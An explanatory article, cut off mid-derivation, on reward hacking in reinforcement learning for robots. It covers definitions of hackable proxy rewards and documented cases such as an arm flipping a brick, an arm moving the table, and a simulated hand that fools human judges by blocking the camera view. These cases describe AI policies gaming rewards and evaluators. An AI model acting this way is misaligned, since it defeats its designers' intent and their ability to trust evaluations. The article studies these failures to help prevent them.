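# Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Robots, and Whether Reusing Learned Skills Limits It

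## Training a robot by reward, and what counts as gaming it

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot, or far more often a simulated copy of it, tries out movements, a program scores each moment of the attempt, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's controller to make high-scoring movements more likely. This method has produced four-legged robots that climb stairs and humanoids that walk over rough ground. It has also produced controllers that earn high scores by moving in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. Some researchers try to prevent this by writing better scoring programs. Others build new behaviour out of movements the robot has already learned, hoping to reduce the number of bad motions that the robot can learn.

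### The training loop

What training changes is the *policy*, or controller: a function, nearly always a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to what its motors do. At each time step the robot is in some *state*, which covers its joint angles and speeds, its posture and the ground beneath it. The policy picks an *action*, physics carries the robot into a new state, and the *reward function* returns a number. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of those numbers over an attempt, with later ones counting for less:

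J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is an average over many attempts, and γ is a discount factor just below 1.

A typical controller is the one that Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained for the four-legged robot ANYmal. Its network runs 50 times a second. It takes in the body's velocity, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, its own previous output and 108 measurements of ground height around the robot, and it puts out a target angle for each joint. The network does not set motor torques directly. A proportional–derivative (PD) controller does that, by a rule that fits on one line:

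torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and the second acts like a damper that resists motion. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gives the knee of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid a k_p of 150 and a k_d of 4, so a motionless knee 0.1 radians (about six degrees) short of its target gets 15 newton-metres of torque. The spring pulls harder the further the joint is from its target, so a policy can use targets to control force as well as pose. For example, it can press a foot into the floor by setting a target angle that the leg will never reach.

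Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 copies of the robot at once on a single graphics card. Each copy took 24 steps, about half a second of simulated time, and all 98,304 steps were then used to update the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO compares the rewards that followed each action with what a second network had predicted, and shifts the policy toward actions that beat the prediction. The copies then continued with the updated policy. An attempt ended when the robot's body hit the ground, or after 20 seconds. After 1,500 updates, in under 20 minutes, the simulated robots climbed 20 cm steps nearly every time. The same network then controlled the real ANYmal as it walked up and down stairs, though the team capped the robot's speed at 0.6 metres per second because its map of the terrain was much worse than the simulated one.

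The discount factor in that work is 0.99, which gives a short horizon at 50 steps a second. A reward one second away counts for 61% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away counts for 8%. Penalties ten seconds away barely affect the total.

### Simulation and the real robot

Most of this training happens in simulation because it would take too long on a real robot. Those 1,500 updates require 147 million decisions, which would take one real ANYmal 34 days of continuous motion. The policies in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) took 1.966 billion decisions, or about fifteen months at the same rate. A simulated robot is also easy to reset after a fall.

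A robot can learn directly on hardware if it is small and built for it. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2 kg four-legged robot, powered from a wall socket, that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. Its feet still wore down, hip covers fractured and leg housings cracked during development, and a leg broke during one learning run. A full-sized humanoid that fell thousands of times would need much more repair.

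*Sim-to-real transfer* means training a policy in simulation and then running it on a real robot. This is difficult because every simulator is inaccurate in some way. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual inaccuracies: links that never bend, motors that respond instantly, batteries whose voltage never drops, and simplified models of friction and contact. The robot's software can also differ between simulation and the real machine. For the bicycle robot in *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026), the PD loop runs 200 times a second in simulation and 8,000 times a second on the real robot.

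These errors matter more under reinforcement learning than they would for a hand-designed controller, because training favors any behavior that scores well, including behavior that exploits the errors. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can excel in simulation by "abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases". A milder symptom appeared when Lupu and colleagues ran ten policies trained in simulation on a real robot, the Open Ant, for ten minutes each. All of them walked in the right direction, but the best one in simulation came sixth in reality. Some of the change in ranking may be noise, since the robot's cables kept tangling in its legs, but the result suggests caution about picking a policy by its simulated score.

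The standard countermeasure is *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator during training so that the policy cannot depend on any one version of it. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot its own friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the sensor readings, and pushed the robots every ten seconds. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, also varied masses, PD gains and the delay before a command takes effect, and ran the resulting policies on two real humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. The reasoning is that, with enough variety, the real world is just one more variation. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (2021) states that this requires reality to lie somewhere inside the randomized range.

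Randomizing the simulation is not always enough on its own. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) traces the technique from a 2017 vision system to a 2018 quadruped. The vision system located real objects to about 1.5 cm after training only on synthetic images, but the quadruped walked only after its developers built a better model of its motors and then randomized what they still could not determine. Rudin and colleagues similarly used a neural network to imitate ANYmal's springy actuators. Randomization should also remove exploits that depend on one exact friction value or delay, but it will not remove those that work across the whole randomized range.

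### Sparse and dense rewards

Suppose the task is to put a mug on a shelf. A *sparse reward* is 1 when the mug is standing on the shelf and 0 otherwise. This closely matches what the designer wants, but it is often useless at the start of training. An untrained policy moves the arm at random and the mug never reaches the shelf, so every attempt scores zero and the algorithm has no information about which attempts were better.

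A *dense shaped reward* gives a robot reward at every time step for partial progress or for features of its motion. ANYmal's is a weighted sum of nine terms. The largest reward for following commands is exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the gap in metres per second between commanded and actual velocity, so a perfect match receives the full amount and an error of half a metre per second receives 37% of it. Other terms penalise bouncing, tilting, motor torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of target and collisions, and one rewards steps that keep a foot in the air longer than half a second. Seo and colleagues report that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, and they use fewer than ten. A reward with only one term can also be dense. The Open Ant learned from the distance it covered in the desired direction since the previous time step, which is dense because it is calculated at every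 time step.

The price of density is that the robot now trains on a substitute. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, make the point about intermediate rewards in general: they can make an otherwise hopeless task learnable, and they put a *proxy reward* in place of the true objective. (One family of dense rewards, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policies unchanged.)

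### When a proxy is hackable

Informally, reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy through behaviour that does not meet the designer's intention. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the idea. Take a proxy reward and a true reward, and write J_proxy and J_true for a policy's expected return under each. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

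J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from policy π to policy π′ raises the proxy score but makes the outcome worse. For example, suppose a household robot has three rooms to clean. The owner values each clean room at 1 point, but the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| π: clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
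| π′: clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |

A proxy that rewarded cleaning both the attic and the bedroom would be safe in this example, even though it ignores the kitchen. If one plan beats another on that proxy, it leads by at least one room, and the kitchen can reduce that lead by at most one, so the plan never does worse on the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a plan can gain the attic but lose the other two rooms, scoring higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

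Under this definition, a proxy is hackable if a bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never move from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues chose this condition because nobody can predict well where reinforcement learning will end up. It makes the standard for an unhackable proxy very strict. Across all randomized policies, a proxy meets it only if one of the two rewards is constant, though restricting the set of policies loosens this. Practically every robot reward is therefore hackable in this sense, so an engineer can learn little from the label alone about whether a given robot will misbehave.

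*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to what engineers see. It starts from a reference policy, such as the walking controller a team already has. When the robot follows this policy, the proxy and the true reward rise and fall together. Hacking occurs if the policy that is best for the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. Both definitions need a true reward to compare against, and nobody has written one down for a walking robot. In practice, people watch the robot or use a simple measure of success.

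### Exploits and failures to learn

A simulated robot that thrashes on the floor instead of walking may have a flawed reward. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes a clear example, in simulation only. Bora removed the penalty on waist rotation from the reward used to train a humanoid on rough terrain. The policy then held the waist twisted at its 45-degree limit on every step, yet all its logged statistics were better than the corrected policy's (falls, for instance, were 2.8% against 5.3%). The reward lacked a term for something Bora cared about, while the physics was fine, so the remedy was to add the term.

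In other cases the reward is reasonable and the simulator or the rules of the task are at fault. Dharna and colleagues describe simulated hide-and-seek players that learned to "surf" on top of boxes, because the physics let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Their collection also includes a simulated humanoid that fell over and slid along on its hips, with its feet almost never touching the floor, after its developers switched off the usual rule that ends an attempt when the torso drops too low. Learned simulators, in which a neural network predicts what the robot's body will do next, can be exploited in the same way. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), a study of the ANYmal D, found that policies trained inside such networks fell in at most 0.2% of imagined episodes but in all 80 episodes run under physics. The training recordings contained no falls,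 so the networks had no data on what falling looks like.

The boundary between flawed rewards and flawed environments is fuzzy, as Dharna and colleagues note. When the hide-and-seek players ran away across an endless floor, the developers added walls to the environment and a penalty for leaving to the reward. The definition from Skalse and colleagues holds the environment fixed, so strictly it covers only flawed rewards. But the same two inequalities describe a simulator exploit if simulated return replaces the proxy reward and real return replaces the true reward.

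A policy can also look terrible because training got stuck in a local optimum, where every small change lowers the score although a much better policy exists further away. For example, Bora's humanoid had to lift one leg, which requires leaning the supporting leg by about 20 degrees. Playing back the designed motion, with no learning, held the foot clear of the ground throughout. A policy that had to discover the lean from reward managed only 1 to 3 degrees. The designed motion almost certainly scored better, but training never reached it. The policy wasn't exploiting the reward, because its score was poor too.

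We can test an odd motion by running the intended behaviour, or a rough hand-made version of it, through the same simulator and reward. If the odd motion scores higher, the reward or the simulator is flawed, and if it scores lower, the learning failed. A motion can be a hack without earning the highest possible reward. Skalse and colleagues note that many known hacks are not optimal even for their own proxy reward.

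### Intended, natural, feasible

People often call a robot's motion "unnatural" when they mean it does the wrong job or would break the robot. A motion is *intended* if it does what the designer wanted. It is *natural* to the degree that it resembles how a person or an animal would do the task. Researchers judge this with human raters or by distance from recorded motion. A motion is *feasible* if a real robot can execute it within its limits of balance, torque, speed and contact.

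In simulation, the ANYmal robots trained by Rudin and colleagues could not climb slopes steeper than 25 degrees, but they learned to slide down them with moderate success. Sliding looks odd, but a designer who wanted the robot at the bottom of the hill would have little reason to object. The team also often saw policies that followed their speed commands while dragging a leg, and it retuned the reward weights before running a policy on the real robot.

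In the opposite case, a motion looks ordinary but the robot cannot do it. Bora's first version of the leg lift kept every joint within its limits, but it placed the robot's centre of mass 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot, where any body would topple. Seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration all failed to get the robot onto one leg, because no policy could follow the motion and stay upright. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees cut the offset to 0.02 metres. Motion recorded from people is more likely to be feasible, because a person kept their balance while performing it, but that balance carries over only approximately to a robot with different proportions and weaker motors.

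A typical reward combines all of this into one number. In the reward for ANYmal, the velocity terms describe the intended task, the penalties on torque and acceleration are meant to make the motion smoother and more natural, and the bonus for long steps is meant to make it look better. The weights on these terms determine how much strain or awkward motion a policy can trade for speed.

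## What robot controllers have exploited

Besides badly chosen weights, policies have exploited the sensors that feed a reward, the people who judge a motion, and the rules and physics of a task. Two collections include many of the documented cases. Dharna and colleagues chose 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind keeps a public list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, open to submissions from anyone. Both cover much more than robots, including video games, evolved creatures and image software.

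### Reward terms

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm was modelled on the Jaco, a commercial arm with six joints and three motorised fingers, and each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds. The policy did not learn when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, so the team added rewards for the intermediate steps. In the published version, the policy received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for getting the brick at least 3 cm above the table and 1 for stacking it, and the reward rose smoothly between these values.

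One version the team tried along the way calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies that point as the brick's bottom face. Flipping the brick moved this face from the table to a full brick's height above it, which raised the score as a small lift would have.

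Popov and colleagues name the error but don't spell out the correction. Measuring from a better point would remove the incentive. Their published reward counts a grasp only at 3 cm, a height they say the brick can reach only when the gripper is holding it. Krakovna and colleagues add that a full description of the goal would require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. The finished policies stacked the bricks from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions, so the arm was capable of the task. Popov and colleagues ran into two more failures while designing the reward. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it never stacked the brick, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began.

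All of those rewards gave credit for partial progress, but a sparse reward can be exploited too. In FetchPush, a simulated task released by OpenAI, a robot arm has to slide a block to a target position on a table. OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* describes the default reward, which is −1 at every step until the block is close enough to the target and 0 once it is there. Krakovna's list includes an arm that got the block to its target by moving the table. A user named Chopra originally reported this in a GitHub issue in 2018.

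That arm was trained with hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the place where the block ended up as the target. An accidental shove that moved the table would therefore have counted as an example of how to move the block, which may be how the behaviour started. Krakovna's list doesn't include a solution, but a programmer could fix the simulated table to the floor or measure the block's position relative to the table instead of the room.

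The list has simpler cases in which the reward formula describes the wrong thing. A simulated pancake-making robot, rewarded for how long its pancake stayed off the ground, threw the pancake as high as it could. A simulated bicycle rode in circles because it was rewarded for riding toward the goal and not penalized for riding away.

### Sensors

In a much-repeated story about a real robot, the owner of a Roomba vacuum cleaner connected a neural network to it, hoping that it would learn to get around without collisions. The owner rewarded speed and penalised hits on the bumper sensors. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

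The only evidence for this story is a Twitter post by someone using the name Custard Smingleigh. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes the post and credits a Tumblr blog for passing it on, but links to no paper, video or code. The quoted text gives no details of the network, the length of training or the exact reward, and it doesn't mention a fix. The story is plausible given the Roomba's hardware. In Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot*, one of the Roomba's developers describes a front bumper with a left and a right switch that close when the robot hits something. A reward based on those switches would miss collisions at the rear.

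*Lego Mindstorms Robots as a Platform for Teaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, 2004) describes a real Lego robot that ran a learning algorithm on board. The robot could turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on a marked track. It avoided curves by alternating left and right turns to back up along the straight section. The designer had given it no reverse action and presumably did not expect it to need one. The robot's sensors were too limited for a reward based on its position along the track, so the designer added a reward for choosing the forward action.

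This kind of mistake is easier to make on hardware. In a simulator, a designer can use the exact position of any object in the reward. On a real robot, someone has to measure those positions. Popov and colleagues point out that even locating their two bricks would take extra instruments in a laboratory.

Simulated sensors can also fail. One task in Krakovna's list required a robot to stack two blocks so that one of them stayed in contact with a sensor on the wall. Because of a bug, the sensor stayed on after contact ended if an object had been pressed against it in a precise way, and a learning system called R2D3 learned to exploit this. R2D3 learns partly from demonstrations, and the demonstrators had stacked the blocks as intended, but their examples did not keep the policy to the intended method when it could also get the reward through the bug.

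### Human judges

If a designer can't write a formula for good motion, people can judge the motion instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots and Atari games this way in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two short clips and picks the one that comes closer to the goal. A second network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the reward. The policy trains on that reward, and the person then compares new clips, mostly pairs for which the network's predictions are least certain.

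According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and judged the resulting flip "a lot less elegant". This is only one example, from the people who developed the method, but it illustrates why human judgment is attractive for teaching natural-looking motion.

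In another task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The policy instead learned to hold the hand in front of the object, as seen from the camera, which looked like a grasp on screen. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the judges seeing only one camera angle. The policy needed no notion of an evaluator to learn this, although OpenAI says such policies "trick the evaluators". Early in training, some of the more or less random hand positions would have looked more like grasping than others. If the judges preferred those clips, the reward network would have learned to score such positions highly, and training would have produced more of them. Lining the hand up with the camera is also much easier than closing the fingers around an object.

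The researchers fixed this without changing the learning algorithm, by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could see depth. The lines help only with depth, and a judge watching a real robot could still miss other things, such as how hard it is gripping.

A policy can also exploit an image classifier that replaces the person. Krakovna's list describes an arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed success. The policy moved the arm in a peculiar way that raised this confidence to 100% without completing the task. The classifier's training pictures had included no failures of that kind, so one fix would be to add some. It is unclear from the entry whether the arm was real or simulated.

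### Task rules and physics

Designers can specify part of what they want from a simulated walker by ending an attempt when it falls. The reward then need not mention posture, because a policy that lies down stops earning anything. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) tried two such rules on a simulated humanoid, ending the attempt either when the distance between head and feet fell below 0.9 metres or when the head came within 1.1 metres of the ground. Learning tended to be sensitive to this choice, as well as to the reward, the algorithm and the network's random starting weights. The humanoid's many joints gave it many ways to exploit gaps in the task or get stuck in a poor solution, and the results included "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits".

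*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the humanoid that slid along on its hips. The experiment rewarded forward progress and stability and penalized energy use. It omitted the usual height rule, which would have ended each episode as soon as the robot lay down.

However, the glide came from a *quality-diversity* search, which is designed to collect a variety of good controllers rather than only the highest-scoring one. The designer first picks some measures of behaviour, which for this humanoid were the share of time that each foot spent on the ground. These two numbers define a grid. One cell holds gaits with both feet down most of the time, another holds gaits that favour the left foot, and so on. The search keeps the best-scoring controller it has found for each cell, and it tries to fill empty cells as well as improve the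 full ones. One corner of the grid is for robots whose feet hardly ever touch the floor, which a robot can achieve by lying on its hips but not by walking upright.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots That Can Adapt like Animals*, had already run a search of this kind on a simulated six-legged robot, with one measure of foot contact for each leg. The search filled even the cell for zero contact on all six feet, which looks impossible, with a robot that flipped onto its back and crawled on its elbows. This behavior didn't need fixing, because the researchers wanted a large stock of different gaits so that a real robot with a damaged leg could find one that still worked.

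Both results show that the rules of the task allowed the motion, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training would have led to it. Reward maximization favors a run over a lower-scoring glide, while a quality-diversity search keeps the glide unless another motion in the same cell scores higher.

Other controllers exploited simulator errors in ways a real robot could not repeat. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They credit the example to a 2019 video by the programmer Code Bullet and attribute the sliding to a force that the physics engine generated when one leg overlapped the other. A simulated runner, rewarded for forward speed, produced such extreme motion that the simulator's numbers overflowed.

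Other exploits take advantage of an incomplete rule and can be physically possible. A simulated four-legged robot had to carry a ball on its back without letting it hit the ground. It let the ball drop into one of its leg joints and wiggled across the floor with the ball wedged there. I don't expect a more accurate simulator to remove a solution like that.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that even the impossible tricks are informative, because they expose an assumption about the world that the designer never thought to check. In the case of the moved table, the designer assumed that the table would stay put, but real tables can move too.

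Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a learning system controlled the physics. The method, PAIRED, trains two robot policies together with a third network that sets their tasks. The task-setter's score is the first policy's return minus the second's, which is meant to favour tasks that are hard but possible. In a robot-control version, the task-setter could apply forces to the robot by changing a joint's resistance during an attempt. It raised its score by applying noticeably stronger forces to the second policy than to the first. The researchers never fully worked out how it distinguished the two policies, and training in this setting did not succeed.

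### How much weight the anecdotes can bear

The main cases differ a good deal in where they happened and in who first reported them.

| Behaviour | Setting | Earliest account | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm flips the brick | Simulation | Popov and colleagues | Measure from a better point (implied) |
| Arm moves the table | Simulation | GitHub issue | None reported in the list |
| Vacuum drives backwards | Real robot, if true | One Twitter post | None reported |
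| Line-follower backs up | Real robot | Vamplew | Reward for moving forward |
| Hand blocks the camera | Simulation | OpenAI | Depth cues for the judges |
| Humanoid glides on its hips | Simulation | Developers' experiment, retold by Dharna and colleagues | Restore the height rule (implied) |
| Six-legged robot crawls on its back | Simulation | Cully and colleagues | None needed |

Only two of the seven involve a real robot, and the source for one of those is the Twitter post. Most exploits turn up in simulation because most training happens there, and a team that spots one will normally fix it before risking a real robot. The low count therefore doesn't mean that real robots are safer from bad rewards.

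Repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) takes both the flipped brick and the moved table from Krakovna's list. Krakovna is also an author of the collection by Dharna and colleagues, so the list and the collection are not independent. Details can also change in retelling. Popov and colleagues wrote of a grasping reward with the wrong reference point, while Krakovna and colleagues describe a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face when the arm is not touching the brick. The original team published a video, so the basic event is not in doubt, but later versions may not be reliable on the exact formula.

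One well-documented case is enough to prove that a particular reward can lead to a specific unwanted behaviour in a particular environment. Engineers can also use a set of cases as a checklist, asking whether their robot could satisfy the reward by moving the furniture, going backwards or blocking the camera.

The collections cannot show how often reward hacking happens, because nobody submits the training runs in which it didn't. They also favour striking cases. In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced the list, Krakovna restricts it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". By April 2020 it had around 60 entries from all of AI. Dharna and colleagues likewise picked their 26 examples for being surprising. Rudin and colleagues often saw a walking robot drag one leg before they retuned their reward. That behaviour is unlikely to get into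 either collection, although it may be a far more common problem than a robot on its back.

Counting how often exploits occur would take repeated runs, because the same settings can produce quite different gaits with different random seeds, as *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* found with its humanoid. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends that researchers describe each type of failure and report how often it occurs. In its example of six policies trained on identical data for a task with a bowl, one policy missed the bowl nine times and three never did. Popov and colleagues trained ten agents for each condition they tested, but they do not report how many flipped the brick.

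## Why dense shaped rewards invite exploitation

The flipped brick, the circling bicycle and the thrown pancake all came from rewards for partial progress. Designers accept the risk of such exploits because a reward for success alone often gives the learning algorithm no signal to learn from.

### Learning from rare success

Suppose a robot must touch, grasp and place a brick to stack it, and that by moving at random it manages each step once in a hundred tries. It will stack the brick about once in a million attempts. A small reward for touching the brick would give PPO something to learn from after about a hundred attempts.

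How much this matters depends on the task. In *Position*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) trained three simulated robots from the IsaacGymEnvs benchmark, each once with its usual dense reward and once with a sparse one. They then scored every policy in a version of the task without training aids.

| Simulated robot | Score after dense reward | Score after sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Allegro hand, manipulating an object | 38,777 | 0 |
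| Humanoid | 7,554 | 5,237 |
| ANYmal | −45 | −2,789 |

With the sparse reward, the hand made no progress, but the humanoid kept about 70% of its score. The humanoid's score fell much further, to 705, when Park and colleagues kept the dense reward but removed the rule that ends an attempt once the torso sinks too low.

Experiments on real robot arms provide similar evidence. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to estimate task progress from camera images and used its estimates as a dense reward. Across eight real tasks, such as inserting parts and completing a circuit, policies trained on this reward succeeded 95.2% of the time, against 68.0% for policies trained on a sparse reward. The learning algorithms also differed, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In simulation the gap was about one percentage point, although training with the dense reward took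 fewer attempts.

### Loops

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a bicycle to balance and ride to a goal, but it rode around its starting point in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. Their first reward counted progress toward the goal but did not penalize moving away. On each lap, the bicycle got 40 to 100 metres closer to a distant goal and then lost the same distance, so it collected reward without making any net progress.

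Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to a bicycle on a line of four positions, with a goal beyond the last one. Each move between positions costs 1 point, and the final move to the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each forward move between positions. Such a move now earns 2 points and a backward move still costs 1, so riding forward and back earns 1. Riding straight to the goal from the far end earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106 points. The bicycle earns more than that after 107 round trips, and it can keep earning points this way indefinitely.

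Klassen's example has no discounting, which favours the loop. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, endless looping is worth about 51 points and riding straight to the goal about 103, so the best policy is to finish. With a discount factor of 0.999, the figures are about 501 and 106, so the best policy is to loop. With discounting, a designer can make finishing the best policy by setting a large enough prize. But the bicycle may still settle into the loop during training before it discovers anything better, because it collects the bonus on its first forward move and receives the prize only when it reaches the goal.

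In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested a one-sided bonus in enough runs to see how reliably it fails. Their agent, which is much simpler than a robot, moves and turns on a 9-by-9 grid and has to find the single gap in a wall or a line of lava. Reaching the goal earns at most 1. The bonus rewards any reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away, and is scaled so that a direct trip earns a total bonus of 1.

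A round trip between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating it forever is worth up to 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, while a direct trip to the goal is worth less than 2. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 training runs, and the finished policies looped in almost every episode.

An obvious fix is to make the penalty for moving away from the goal equal to the reward for approaching it. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a benchmark task for simulated robots, the reward is the previous distance to the goal minus the current distance, times a constant. A robot that advances a metre and then backs off a metre gets a net reward of zero.

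### Hovering

Some dense rewards depend on how close the robot is to its goal, even if it has stopped getting closer. Suppose an arm has to push a plug into a socket, and at every step it receives a reward equal to the fraction of the starting distance it has covered. If it holds the plug still with 5% of the distance left, it receives 0.95 per step. Inserting the plug ends the attempt and gives a bonus of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, holding the plug there forever is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.99) = 95, so the best policy never inserts it.

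The designer could raise the bonus above 95, or let the attempt continue after success, with the robot earning 1 per step while the plug is in. Finishing would then earn 100, compared with 95 for waiting. But if one insertion in ten knocks the plug out of reach for good, trying to insert it earns only about 90 on average, and waiting is again the better choice.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer attempts or a delayed finish. A bonus that the robot can collect only once per milestone avoids this accumulation, but it can still change which route the robot prefers. Conversely, if penalties outweigh rewards at a typical step, a robot can raise its total reward by falling over and ending the attempt.

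### Flat peaks

A reward can encourage unwanted motion even when it is highest for exactly the right behaviour. Bora found this in a simulated humanoid whose legs and waist were controlled by a policy trained with PPO. Bora argues that a curriculum can also mislead training, and describes one that kept advancing although the policy lacked the skill the curriculum was meant to check.

The humanoid's reward for following speed commands has the same formula as ANYmal's. When the command is to stand still, a robot drifting at speed v receives

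exp(−v²/σ²), with σ = 0.5 metres per second.

When the command is to stand still, a robot that does so earns a reward of 1. Drifting at 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 metres per second earns 0.99, 0.96 or 0.85, respectively. A policy trained on this reward crept forward whenever it was given that command.

Bora's proof of why this happens is short. Let g(v) stand for every other effect of drifting on the return. For example, a robot may find it easier to balance while stepping slightly forward than while standing still. The total is

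f(v) = exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v).

The exponential peaks at v = 0, where its slope is zero, so the slope of the total there is g′(0). If g′(0) is even slightly positive, some slow drift scores higher than standing still.

The proof shows that the robot will drift, but not how fast. If drifting were worth 0.4 points per metre per second, the total reward would be highest at about 0.05 metres per second, or three metres a minute. A stronger incentive would make the robot drift faster.

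Bora's fix is to subtract an *L1 penalty*, λ|v|, which is proportional to speed and, unlike the exponential, has a sharp corner at zero. The slope of the score just above v = 0 becomes g′(0) − λ. If λ is larger than g′(0), the score falls as soon as the robot starts to move, so standing still scores higher than any slow drift. Bora applied the penalty only when the command was to stand still, with a weight of 1.5, and then measured drifts of 0.01 to 0.04 metres per second. Bora doesn't give the earlier drift speed, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

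### Unmentioned joints

Bora's twisted waist has a similar explanation. Bora had dropped the penalty on waist rotation because it came from the reward for another robot, which turns with its hips. The policy that held its waist at the 45-degree limit fell less often than the corrected policy and earned more reward (27.4 against 25.7), so an engineer reading only the logs would have picked it. Some of the difference in reward may be because the corrected policy was subject to a penalty that the twisted one wasn't, but this cannot explain the lower fall rate.

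A joint's angle affects the reward even if no term is assigned to it, perhaps by making balance a little easier. If the total reward keeps rising as the joint turns in one direction, the best angle is at the joint's limit, q_max. A penalty μ(q − q₀)², where q is the joint's angle and q₀ its preferred angle, grows faster the further the joint turns from q₀. At q_max, it grows at a rate of 2μ(q_max − q₀). If the other terms rise more slowly than that at q_max, the best angle is short of the limit.

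In the final version, Bora gave the waist a target angle of up to 40 degrees to either side and rewarded the policy for matching it, so that the robot could still twist on command. This reward is another flat-topped exponential, so an error of 4.6 degrees still receives 85% of the maximum. The waist's average error was about 3 to 4 degrees.

These measurements come from one simulated humanoid, one author and one random seed. The proof about flat peaks applies to any robot with the same kind of reward, but one series of policies is too little evidence to estimate how often the problem occurs in real projects.

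*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) independently supports the finding about missing joints. Jeon and colleagues trained a simulated MIT Humanoid to run. When the reward had no term for the joints that turn the legs inward or outward, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward. They think this made it steadier from side to side early in training, when falls were frequent. The robot kept this gait and often fell in fast turns.

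### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best behaviour. The designer chooses a function Φ of the state, called the *potential*, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor used in training. Ng and colleagues proved that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. They also proved that the form is necessary if the designer assumes nothing more about the task. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other change to it can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

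The bonuses cancel when the learning algorithm adds them up. Over the first three moves, the discounted total is

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀,

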